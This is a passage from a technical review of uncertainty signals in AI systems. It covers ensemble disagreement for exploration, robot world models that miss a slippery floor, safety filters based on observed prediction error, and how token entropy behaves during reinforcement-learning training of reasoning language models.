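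They then trained ten-member ensembles on 57 Atari games with three seeds. The new priority gave a higher median score than prediction error did in an otherwise identical ensemble. Because the ensemble's members shared most of their layers, each training iteration took only 12 percent longer than for a single network on a GPU, but it took 60 percent longer on a CPU. Sharing layers reduces computation, but it may also make the members' errors more alike.

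### When seeking information pays off

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed what an agent would learn if it maximised various exploration rewards perfectly. One of their examples is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

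The agent chooses play if it is rewarded for surprising observations, or if it is rewarded for rarely seen observations over at least 64 steps. Over any finite period, a reward for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which possible world is real, makes it choose inspection instead.

Viteri and colleagues proved that total information gain always favours better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a probability above zero. This result can fail with infinitely many worlds. In the alarm example, every policy gains the same total of two bits over unlimited time. An agent that skipped inspection becomes increasingly confident that a silent alarm will never ring, but can never be certain.

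How rewards add up over time also matters. In another example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one by one. Information gain is higher for the first action, but two rewards based on how far the agent's beliefs move are higher for the second, because several small changes can have a larger total than a single large change.

The proof concerns exact information gain, which ensemble disagreement only approximates. In the alarm example, disagreement should work if the members have all learned the display's probabilities but differ about the alarm. But ten members can represent at most ten possibilities. If all ten predict that the alarm will stay silent, inspecting it earns no disagreement reward, so the agent has no reason to check. A small ensemble can easily violate the condition that every possible world starts with nonzero probability.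 Adding fixed random networks makes the members more varied but doesn't ensure that any of them will predict the ring.

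## A robot's world model on a slippery floor: disagreement that falls as errors grow

An ensemble can also miss a danger because none of its members uses the evidence they all receive. Khan and Šiljak found this in a robot's world model. When they made a simulated floor slippery, the model's errors nearly tripled, but disagreement among the ensemble's members fell.

The result matters because some robots rely on ensemble disagreement for safety. UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a predicted situation as unsafe if an ensemble of predictors disagrees too much about it, and overrides actions that would lead to it. The method is meant to catch situations absent from the world model's training data, such as a floor that has turned slippery.

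### The task and the model

In Push-T, a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle, touching it at only one point. The task dates from 2021 and became popular in 2023, partly because it is easy to simulate and score, according to *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026).

Khan and Šiljak used a world model from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its first part is DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a huge collection of pictures. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. Zhou and colleagues left this encoder's weights unchanged and trained only the second part, a predictor that takes the robot's actions and the features of recent frames and outputs the features of the next frame. The predictor learns from recordings of robot movements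 and needs no rewards.

To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal and imagines the results of many action sequences. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest cost

$$\text{cost}=\|\hat z_T-z_g\|^2$$

where ẑ_T stands for the predicted features at the end of the sequence and z_g for the features of the goal picture. In Zhou and colleagues' own test on 50 Push-T goals, this worked 90 percent of the time. It worked only 44 percent of the time when the encoder summarised the whole image in one list of numbers, which loses detail about where things are.

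The predictor outputs a single prediction with no estimate of its reliability, so Khan and Šiljak trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on a random sample of the recordings. All three shared the frozen encoder. Each member's input covers the last three frames and includes the pusher's position and velocity as numbers, but not the block's, so a member can infer the block's speed only by comparing frames.

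A distance between features has no physical meaning, so the researchers also trained a probe to estimate the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance between the probe's estimate for a predicted frame and the block's true position in the simulator. They measured it in pixels, in a frame 512 pixels wide where the block is 120 pixels across. The probe was typically off by 2.7 pixels on held-out recordings but by 4.8 in the live simulations, which is large compared with the typical physical error of 7.9. To cancel much of the probe's error, they compared each run with an otherwise identical run in which nothing changed.

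### One step ahead and many steps ahead

The ensemble can run in two modes. In monitoring, the members receive the last three real frames and predict only the next one. In an imagined sequence, they start from one real frame and then use their own predictions as input for up to 50 steps. A planner needs the second mode because it has to compare actions before taking any.

Disagreement was useful for monitoring under familiar conditions. Over 9,400 predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, where 1 would mean that ranking the predictions by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error. Its AUROC for identifying the worst quarter of predictions was 0.80. The block's movement accounted for part of both results, but a correlation of 0.41 remained after the researchers held movement constant.

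In imagined sequences, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement and error both kept growing, so pooling all the steps makes disagreement look like a better signal than it is. The number of steps elapsed ranked the pooled errors just as well as disagreement among the three neural networks did.

### Changing the floor and the lights

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs. They used monitoring because a change made after an imagined sequence has begun can't reach the model's input. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the matching run without the change.

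| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so that the block slides on after a push | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between the pusher and the block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00, then 0.74 two steps later |
| Different lighting, with the same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The harmless change of lighting raised disagreement the most. (The block moved exactly as before, so the 1.04 comes from the probe misjudging the relit image.) An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5 percent of unchanged runs, went off in only 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor.

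Correcting for the probe's errors increased the slippery floor's effect on physical error from 2.79 to 3.04 times. The shove is weaker evidence. Its first disagreement figure had to be 1.00 because the shove did not yet appear in the ensemble members' input. By the second figure, the block may have been lying still away from the pusher, which would make its next position easy to predict.

Disagreement had a correlation of 0.57 with how far the block moved, so differences in movement could have distorted these comparisons. This happened in a separate test, where disagreement fell as friction rose. Blocks with more friction also moved less, and the relationship vanished when the researchers compared steps with equal movement. On the slippery floor, the block moved almost twice as far, which should have raised disagreement. But when Khan and Šiljak sorted the steps into five groups by distance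 moved, disagreement was 14 to 45 percent lower on the slippery floor in every group.

A good measure of uncertainty could rise with the block's speed, because fast movement is rarer in the training data, as they note themselves. So they go too far when they also argue that a signal which follows speed can't be measuring uncertainty, because speed is a property of the scene and uncertainty is a property of the model. The drop in disagreement on the slippery floor is much better evidence against the signal.

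Why disagreement fell instead of staying level is less clear. One possibility, which they don't test, is that disagreement depends on whether the pusher is touching the block. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so all three members may have learned that an untouched block stays where it is. If the pusher left the block at position 200 and the block slid on to 216, all three would predict 200, so their disagreement would be zero and their error would be 16 pixels. The longer the block slid untouched, the more often they would agree on the wrong answer. Comparing disagreement on the two floors only at moments without contact would test this.

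### The evidence that the predictors didn't use

If the frozen features had lost all trace of the sliding, no predictor could have responded to it. To check whether they had, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell from three frames' features whether the floor had turned slippery. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for frames from before the change, so the features contained some evidence of the sliding. The evidence was weaker for the change in friction, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.60.

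They next altered the members' input. In one version, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of movement. On the slippery floor the block typically travelled 46 pixels across the three frames, so this took away a lot of information. If the members were using the block's movement, their predictions should have become much worse, but their error in feature space rose by less than 3 percent. The fully trained model that Zhou and colleagues released did very slightly better without the movement.

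In another version, the earlier frames came from a different run. This raised the error by 6 to 65 percent, depending on the model and the floor, and disagreement by 24 to 28 percent. The predictors therefore use the earlier frames, but they barely use how the block moved between them.

This explains why the ensemble's disagreement couldn't serve as a warning. Disagreement can't reveal movement that no member's prediction depends on, just as entropy can't reveal a coin that an agent's features leave out. The members' predictions did depend somewhat on movement, since removing it changed disagreement by about 5 percent. Still, the evidence is more direct than for the CoinRun agent, because Khan and Šiljak changed the input and measured the effect on the predictions.

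Little in the training data required the predictors to learn about the block's movement. If a block moves only when pushed, the current frame and the next action are almost enough to predict where it goes. Every recording also used the same friction, so a predictor could fit the data without representing friction.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed rules

Khan and Šiljak explain the pattern with a standard distinction from statistics. Let *x* be the model's input and *y* the outcome it has to predict. The probability of seeing both is

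$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Ensemble members tend to disagree about inputs that were rare in training, so their disagreement can reveal a change in *p*(*x*), the kinds of input that the model receives, such as one caused by new lighting. A slippery floor changes *p*(*y* | *x*), the rule that connects inputs to outcomes, and disagreement doesn't reveal that change if the inputs still look ordinary.

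However, the slippery floor changed the inputs to some extent as well as the rule, as the classifier's success shows. A block that slides with nothing touching it is an unfamiliar sight, at least across three frames, so the inputs would have been partly unfamiliar for a predictor that used movement.

This affects Khan and Šiljak's argument that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help. They reason that new starting weights change how the members extrapolate from the information they use, but can't make up for information they all ignore. That is convincing for members trained like theirs, but the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues added to their ensembles may be an exception. If those networks received all three frames, training would cancel their response only to familiar movements, so the members might disagree when an untouched block slid past. Khan and Šiljak list such an ensemble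 among the experiments still to run.

They would prefer predictors that infer the current physics from recent movement. Some legged robots already do something similar, estimating friction, load and terrain from about half a second of their own history. Training on many levels of friction would probably solve the slippery-floor problem, but the same problem might recur with something else that was constant in the training data.

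### How much the experiment can establish

The ensemble is the weakest part of the study. Its members received about 5 percent of the released model's training steps, and their errors on held-out recordings were more than twice as large as that model's. Longer training might have made them disagree in more useful places. The released model's insensitivity to movement suggests that training time isn't the main problem, but disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so nobody knows how an ensemble of fully trained models would behave on the slippery floor.

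Having only three members seems to matter less. In a smaller set of 30 runs, every pair of members gave the same result as all three together, with disagreement on the slippery floor between 0.78 and 0.84 times its normal level. The classifier may have detected the unusual places where the block ended up instead of the sliding itself.

The experiment also covers only one task and one world model, in a simulator with no randomness. It provides good evidence that disagreement can fall while errors grow, and a plausible explanation of why, but it can't show how often this happens in other robots.

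### Other world models

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different failure in models of the Dreamer family, which learn their own encoder and carry a memory from step to step. They trained five one-step predictors for each model and generated imagined sequences of 50 steps in four simulated control tasks. When a sequence started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among the predictors started high but soon dropped to its normal level, even as the imagined motion drifted further from what the simulator would have produced.

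They attribute this to the model pulling imagined sequences towards situations that were common in training. For example, if an imagined robot is falling over, the model may return it to an ordinary running motion, on which all five predictors agree. The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, perhaps because the common situations were often successful.

Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the drop may be regression to the mean. That can't explain the familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed low while errors accumulated. In DINO-WM, by contrast, Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps but became less reliable for ranking the errors.

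In the study closest to theirs, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), Vakalis tested five predictors built on the same kind of frozen encoder in a simulated running task. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Vakalis changed only the actions, so disagreement can stop tracking error even when the physics stays the same.

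The 0.68 also isn't directly comparable with Khan and Šiljak's 0.56, because the 0.68 concerns errors in features. In their experiment too, disagreement ranked feature errors much better than physical ones. An ensemble can be good at predicting errors in its own feature space but much worse at predicting how far the block will be from where the robot expects it.

Vakalis also tried adding a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement signal. This helped slightly in the models used to design the combined score, but made the ranking worse in two other families of world model. In one of them, the correlation fell from 0.776 for disagreement alone to 0.756. Plain disagreement was therefore the most reliable signal tested across different models, even though it failed with random actions.

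Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They argue that world models hallucinate mainly where training data are thin, and that signals from inside the model can reveal where this will happen. One of their signals resembles ensemble disagreement, but it compares predictions that a single model generates from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks, each of their three signals correlated with prediction error at about 0.80 in absolute value.

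They had the same problem with movement, since busy scenes raised all three signals. Dividing each signal by the amount of movement made it a better detector. Their result doesn't contradict Khan and Šiljak's, because the held-out sequences came from the tasks used in training, with the same physics. Sparse training data can explain errors in those sequences, while the slippery floor causes errors in scenes that may look ordinary.

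### Checking predictions against what happens

A simpler signal, observed prediction error, did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its normal level. Khan and Šiljak measured it by comparing each prediction with the frame that arrived one step later. After the 80-pixel shove, it flagged 85 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for disagreement.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on this idea. At each step the robot measures the distance between the features it predicted and the features of the new camera image. The filter uses recent distances to set a radius *q*, then looks for the most dangerous state within that radius of the next prediction:

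$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

*V* is a learned estimate of how safe a state is. If the result is too low, a backup policy takes over. When the world model has been accurate, *q* is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

The radius adapts as the robot acts. In the robot-arm experiments, it starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. That percentile rises by 4 points if the next error is larger than the radius and falls by 1 point if not, so the steps balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A separate upper limit excludes states too far from the prediction to be realistic.

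One of Cao and Bansal's tests closely resembles the slippery floor. A simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the score looked the same inside and outside the zone. Observed error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

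Disagreement did respond in some of their other tests. When a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled. It had the fewest accidents when the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its camera images, but it left many tasks unfinished. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm jerked suddenly. A sudden jerk is an unusual action, so this fits the idea that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs. With delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's method saved twice as many runs as the best of the other methods.

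Observed error is available only after the robot has acted, so a planner can't use it to compare imagined sequences, and it may come too late if the first mistake is serious. It also includes chance, like the prediction error that kept curious agents in front of a noisy television. In the tomato experiment, it spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, although nothing was wrong.

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the delay by training a separate network on real transitions to check whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. On two navigation tasks with the released DINO-WM models, the network detected bad predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80. But it learns which transitions are possible under the old physics, so on a newly slippery floor it might classify the same wrong prediction as possible.

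### Perturbing a robot's policy

Some robots have no separate world model, only a large policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Training several of these policies is expensive. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) instead make four copies of one trained policy, add small random changes to some of each copy's weights, and measure how much the copies and the original differ in the movements they propose. If the training data firmly determine what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should make little difference.

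They tested this on 6,000 simulated runs in which the background or the objects' position or appearance had changed. The average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was 0.866. Measuring how much several movements sampled from the unchanged policy varied gave 0.814. A run in an unfamiliar scene counted as a positive case only if the robot failed, unlike in a novelty test.

Run length may explain some of the score, however. Lee and Har score each run by its highest disagreement, and failed runs often continue until time runs out, which gives them more chances to reach a high value. Comparing runs over the same number of steps would remove this advantage.

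The perturbation method scored 0.862 on a real robot arm that had trained with a green cup and then had to pick up a black one. Random network distillation, which measures only how unfamiliar the input is, scored 0.948. None of these tests changed the physics. The perturbed copies have the same inputs and nearly the same weights as the original policy, so if that policy does not use information about how an object slides, the copies may well agree with it on the wrong movement.

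## Reasoning language models: entropy as a gauge of training

A language model can also be a policy. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so policy entropy has the same formula as in CoinRun, but with many more actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.5 nats, compared with 2.7 in CoinRun.

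Researchers usually average this token entropy over whole responses and plot the average during training. Many worry that a model whose entropy has become very low has stopped exploring solutions that might be better.

### Training with checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in maths and coding. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and it earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. A common training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and compares their rewards:

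$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*A* is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the others. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages.

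Entropy usually falls steeply during this training, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied it in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Unless they intervened, entropy fell to nearly zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy.

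### An equation for accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a single equation fitted the relation between entropy *H* and accuracy *R* on test problems:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Because *e* raised to the entropy is the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 70, with accuracy in percent, the model scores 30 at an entropy of 0.69 nats, 48 at 0.10 and 50 at zero, so once entropy reaches 0.10, further training can add only two points.

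This is the strongest case for using entropy as a gauge. The equation fitted more than 200 measurements per curve with two constants, in both maths and coding. For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for one model.

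A close fit between entropy and accuracy within a training run is weaker evidence than it looks, because both change quickly at first and slowly later. If each closed half of the remaining distance to its final level every 100 steps, plotting one against the other would give a perfectly straight line even if neither affected the other. It would be useful to forecast final accuracy from early accuracy alone, since entropy is only worth consulting if it improves on that forecast.

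### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also explain the fall mathematically. In the simplest version of their result, one update changes each token's logit by a learning rate η times the token's advantage, and the entropy changes by about

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that the model already favours are also the ones that do better than average.

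Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.500 nats. The right token earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and η is 0.1.

| Right token | Advantages of the likely and unlikely tokens | Covariance | Entropy after one update (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one | 0.2 and −0.8 | 0.22 | 0.478 |
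| The unlikely one | −0.2 and 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.522 |

The model is learning the right answer in both rows, but its entropy falls in one and rises in the other. In the second row, entropy would keep rising until the two tokens were equally likely, then fall as the right one became more likely. Entropy falls in most real training because the answers the model gives most often tend to be right more often than its other answers. Consistent with this, the covariance was higher for easier problems.

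A later study, *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change. These results support the mechanism well, but the covariance depends only on which tokens the reward favoured, so it can't show whether the model learned anything useful from the reward.

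Entropy can fall even when the reward contains no information. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), researchers gave a Qwen maths model random rewards, and its entropy fell steadily under PPO's usual clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the role of clipping and reaches the conclusion in its title. The upper clipping limit (clip-high) restricts how much an unlikely token's probability can rise after it is rewarded, so it tends to keep the already likely tokens dominant. A fall in entropy may therefore be partly an effect of this setting.

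### Controlling entropy during training

Cui and colleagues kept entropy high during training with a method called KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than with GRPO. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 percent with GRPO to 40.6 percent with KL-Cov for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for one with 32 billion. The equation suggests instead that keeping entropy high should keep accuracy low.

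The equation holds only for runs in which nobody controls the entropy. Higher entropy also isn't necessarily better. An ordinary entropy bonus, tuned to keep entropy steady, did no better than the other methods. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they saw no relationship between performance and the entropy levels they imposed, and that their equation may not be universal.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the link more broadly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) also reports better accuracy on maths benchmarks from a method that steers entropy towards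 a target based on its initial value.

Jin and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance during training. They measured performance as average accuracy over 64 attempts and as the share of problems answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with at least one right in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
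| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Falling entropy therefore accompanied better coding and worse instruction-following in the same model. On the maths benchmarks, it had little consistent relation to average accuracy but tended to accompany fewer problems solved at least once. The drop in problems solved makes sense because repeated attempts are most useful when they differ. If each of 64 attempts independently has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 96 percent of the time, whereas 64 copies of the same wrong answer all fail.

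These correlations come from one model trained only on maths, and anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with entropy. They rule out a general rule for converting entropy into accuracy, but they don't show what would happen in another model. The run with controlled entropy is better evidence because it shows directly that accuracy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

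The training data can also change entropy without changing performance much. Jin and colleagues found that smaller training sets led to lower entropy, but a model trained on roughly 600 problems did about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000.

### Collapse and overconfidence

As entropy falls, it may also become a poorer guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave higher probabilities to tokens in its correct responses than to tokens in its incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probabilities in both groups and narrowed the gap between them, which made the model's confidence less useful for identifying correct answers.

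Jin and colleagues tested the connection with entropy by varying the weight of the entropy term. A negative weight, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse, and positive weights reduced it. Across the four settings, the more severe the entropy collapse, the greater the overconfidence. Because the researchers set the weights themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation within one run would be, though the weight may also affect calibration in other ways.

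Jin and colleagues' results also bear on the idea that entropy detects novelty. Sedlmeier and colleagues had tracked average entropy during training only on familiar CoinRun levels. Jin and colleagues measured the language model's entropy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It fell on both but faster on the familiar kind, a difference that is necessary for detecting novelty from entropy. But a prompt's entropy correlated only weakly with whether the model answered it correctly.

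Low entropy can also be the goal of training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative average token entropy as the only reward, without checking answers. As the title indicates, this can improve reasoning, presumably because a model that already favours right answers then gives them more consistently. But entropy can't be an independent check on a model trained this way, because the training lowers it whether the answers are right or wrong.

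### Six training methods compared

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The table compares GTPO with GRPO and KL-Cov, and each cell lists the 3-billion-parameter model's figures first. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most probable token.

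| Model | Greedy accuracy on MATH500 | At least one right in 64 | Variety of correct strategies, relative to before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.6% / 36.0% | 92.8% / 94.8% | 100% / 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% / 71.8% | 93.0% / 93.0% | 94.2% / 89.6% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% / 68.6% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 94.8% / 92.3% |
| GTPO | 61.0% / 71.0% | 85.6% / 89.6% | 83.7% / 85.9% |

Someone watching only GTPO's entropy might have stopped the run as a failure, yet both models ended up far more accurate than they started. But GTPO solved the fewest problems when given 64 tries at each, and it retained the least variety in its correct strategies.

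Cui and colleagues' equation predicts the highest accuracy at zero entropy, and GTPO's accuracy doesn't by itself contradict it. But if every method followed the same curve, GTPO should have come first, and on MATH500 it came last of the six methods at the smaller model size and second-last at the larger. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training than some of the other methods, and its average over five benchmarks was the best at the larger size but fifth-best at the smaller.

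The study trained each combination only once. With 500 problems, a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about two points, not counting random variation between training runs. Many of the differences in rank could therefore be noise, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is best. But the gains on MATH500 were 12 and 35 points, which is large enough to be strong evidence that a model can keep most of its gain in accuracy with almost no entropy.

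### Two phrasings of one answer

Token entropy can't distinguish variety in wording from variety in meaning. Suppose every word is one token, and a model answers a question with "The answer is 12" or "It comes to 12", each half the time. Its entropy is 0.69 nats at the first token and zero afterwards, because the first word determines the rest. The average is 0.17 nats per token. Another model answers "The answer is 12" or "The answer is 15", each half the time. All its entropy is at the last token, but the average is still 0.17 nats.

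If we add together the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, the first model's entropy is zero and the second's is 0.69. Researchers call this semantic entropy. It is similar to the merged entropy of ProcGen agents, which adds together the probabilities of buttons that have the same effect. We can test in the game whether two buttons have the same effect, but a person or program has to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

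Even entropy over complete responses combines several things. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* splits it exactly according to whether the response is right:

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y\mid \text{right})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid \text{wrong})$$

*Y* is the response, *R* is whether it is correct, and *p* is the probability that it is correct. If a model spreads half its probability evenly over four correct responses and the other half evenly over ten wrong ones, its entropy is 2.54 nats. The table shows two ways training could reduce this to 1.39.

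| After training | Accuracy | Correct responses still in use | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely correct responses and no wrong ones | 100% | 4 | 1.39 |
| One correct response half the time, otherwise one of four wrong ones | 50% | 1 | 1.39 |

The first model has learned to solve the problem, while the second is no more accurate than before and now produces only one of its four original correct responses. Entropy falls by the same amount in both, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

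In the six-method study, average token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones for all 12 trained models. To rule out problem difficulty as the cause, the researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same problems, using between 40 and 57 problems for each model. The difference remained clear in all but the two GTPO models, whose entropy was close to zero. So token entropy carries some information about which responses are wrong, but that information is hard to detect once training has removed nearly all the entropy.

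Entropy also varies a lot within a response. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that it is higher at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", and when the model checks or corrects its own work. A model that checks its work more often could therefore have higher average entropy without being less sure of its answer.

### Entropy inside the model

The measurements so far in this section all come from the model's output, but Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, also measured entropy at the earlier layers. A language model passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an adjustment to those numbers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tan and colleagues also applied this matrix to the list after each earlier layer, which gives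 a probability distribution, and therefore an entropy, for every layer.

In all the models Tan and colleagues examined, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero in the last ones. Qwen models narrowed their predictions gradually, while Llama models did so abruptly in the last three layers. They also compared the entropy before and after each layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token's list of numbers separately. In Qwen3-4B, these modules raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, barely changed it in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. The researchers describe these stages as exploring, integrating knowledge and converging on an answer.

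Entropy at the intermediate layers can distinguish two models that reach nearly the same final entropy in different ways. But high entropy in an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is considering many answers. The matrix is meant for the last layer, and an early layer may hold a clear answer in a form that the matrix can't decode. The entropy also depends on scale, because the printed formula for the intermediate layers omits the normalisation that the model applies before its final output. Without it, doubling every number in the list doubles the token scores and lowers the entropy, just as multiplying the rewards by ten did for a maximum-entropy agent.

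Tan and colleagues used the measurements to choose which intermediate layer's predictions to train first. They picked the last layer whose feed-forward module raised entropy, trained its predictions briefly, and then trained the whole model with GRPO. This increased average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 55.1 to 58.5 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 24.1 to 27.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

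They compared the chosen layer with two others in each of four models, and the chosen layer did best every time. Picking layers at random would achieve that about once in 81 tries. But the margin was only 0.2 points in Qwen3-4B. In both Llama-based models, the chosen layer was also the latest of the three, so a preference for late layers would explain those two results equally well. The experiment supports using the entropy pattern to choose a layer to train, but it doesn't show that an early layer is exploring. Researchers could test whether entropy in the middle layers predicts wrong answers better than output entropy does.

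### Falling entropy as a warning

An early warning would be valuable because training runs are expensive and can fail suddenly. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) list shrinking entropy among the signals that can reveal problems in training well before the overall reward does. Their agents are much smaller than language models and attack simulated computer networks, which is meant to help defenders prepare.

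But they also list falling entropy as a sign of convergence, the normal end of successful learning, and changes in entropy as a sign that the agent is moving from exploring to exploiting. For collapse, they look for action probabilities that are too concentrated. Entropy alone can't separate these cases, because an agent that has settled on an attack that works can have the same entropy as one that has settled on a useless network ping.

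The training schedule can produce the same decline. Their main agent, a form of DQN, takes random actions with a probability that normally falls from 90 to 10 percent over 5,000 steps. With 15 actions, this schedule alone would reduce the entropy of the agent's behaviour from about 2.66 to 0.56 nats, even if the agent learned nothing. A fair test of the warning would be to record entropy early in many runs and check whether it was lower in those that later failed than in those that converged successfully.

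An alarm triggered by rapidly falling entropy would be particularly misleading for language models. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the fall happened in the same 200 steps as most of the improvement, so the alarm would have gone off while the models were improving fastest.

One run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* failed outright. The larger model trained with Clip-Cov, a method related to KL-Cov, dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 percent on MATH500 within 400 steps. Over the same period, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. These changes are more specific signs of failure than entropy, because a model that is only becoming more decisive still finishes its answers.

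Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, similarly advises checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses when entropy collapses and then explodes. A rising reward doesn't guarantee that training is going well either, since in one of Verma's runs the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

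## Simulated emotion: uncertainty read as arousal or feeling

Some researchers treat an agent's uncertainty as part of something like an emotion. Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions, valence (how good or bad the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger, for example, has negative valence and high arousal. Most proposals that connect these dimensions to uncertainty come from active inference, a mathematical framework of how organisms perceive and act.

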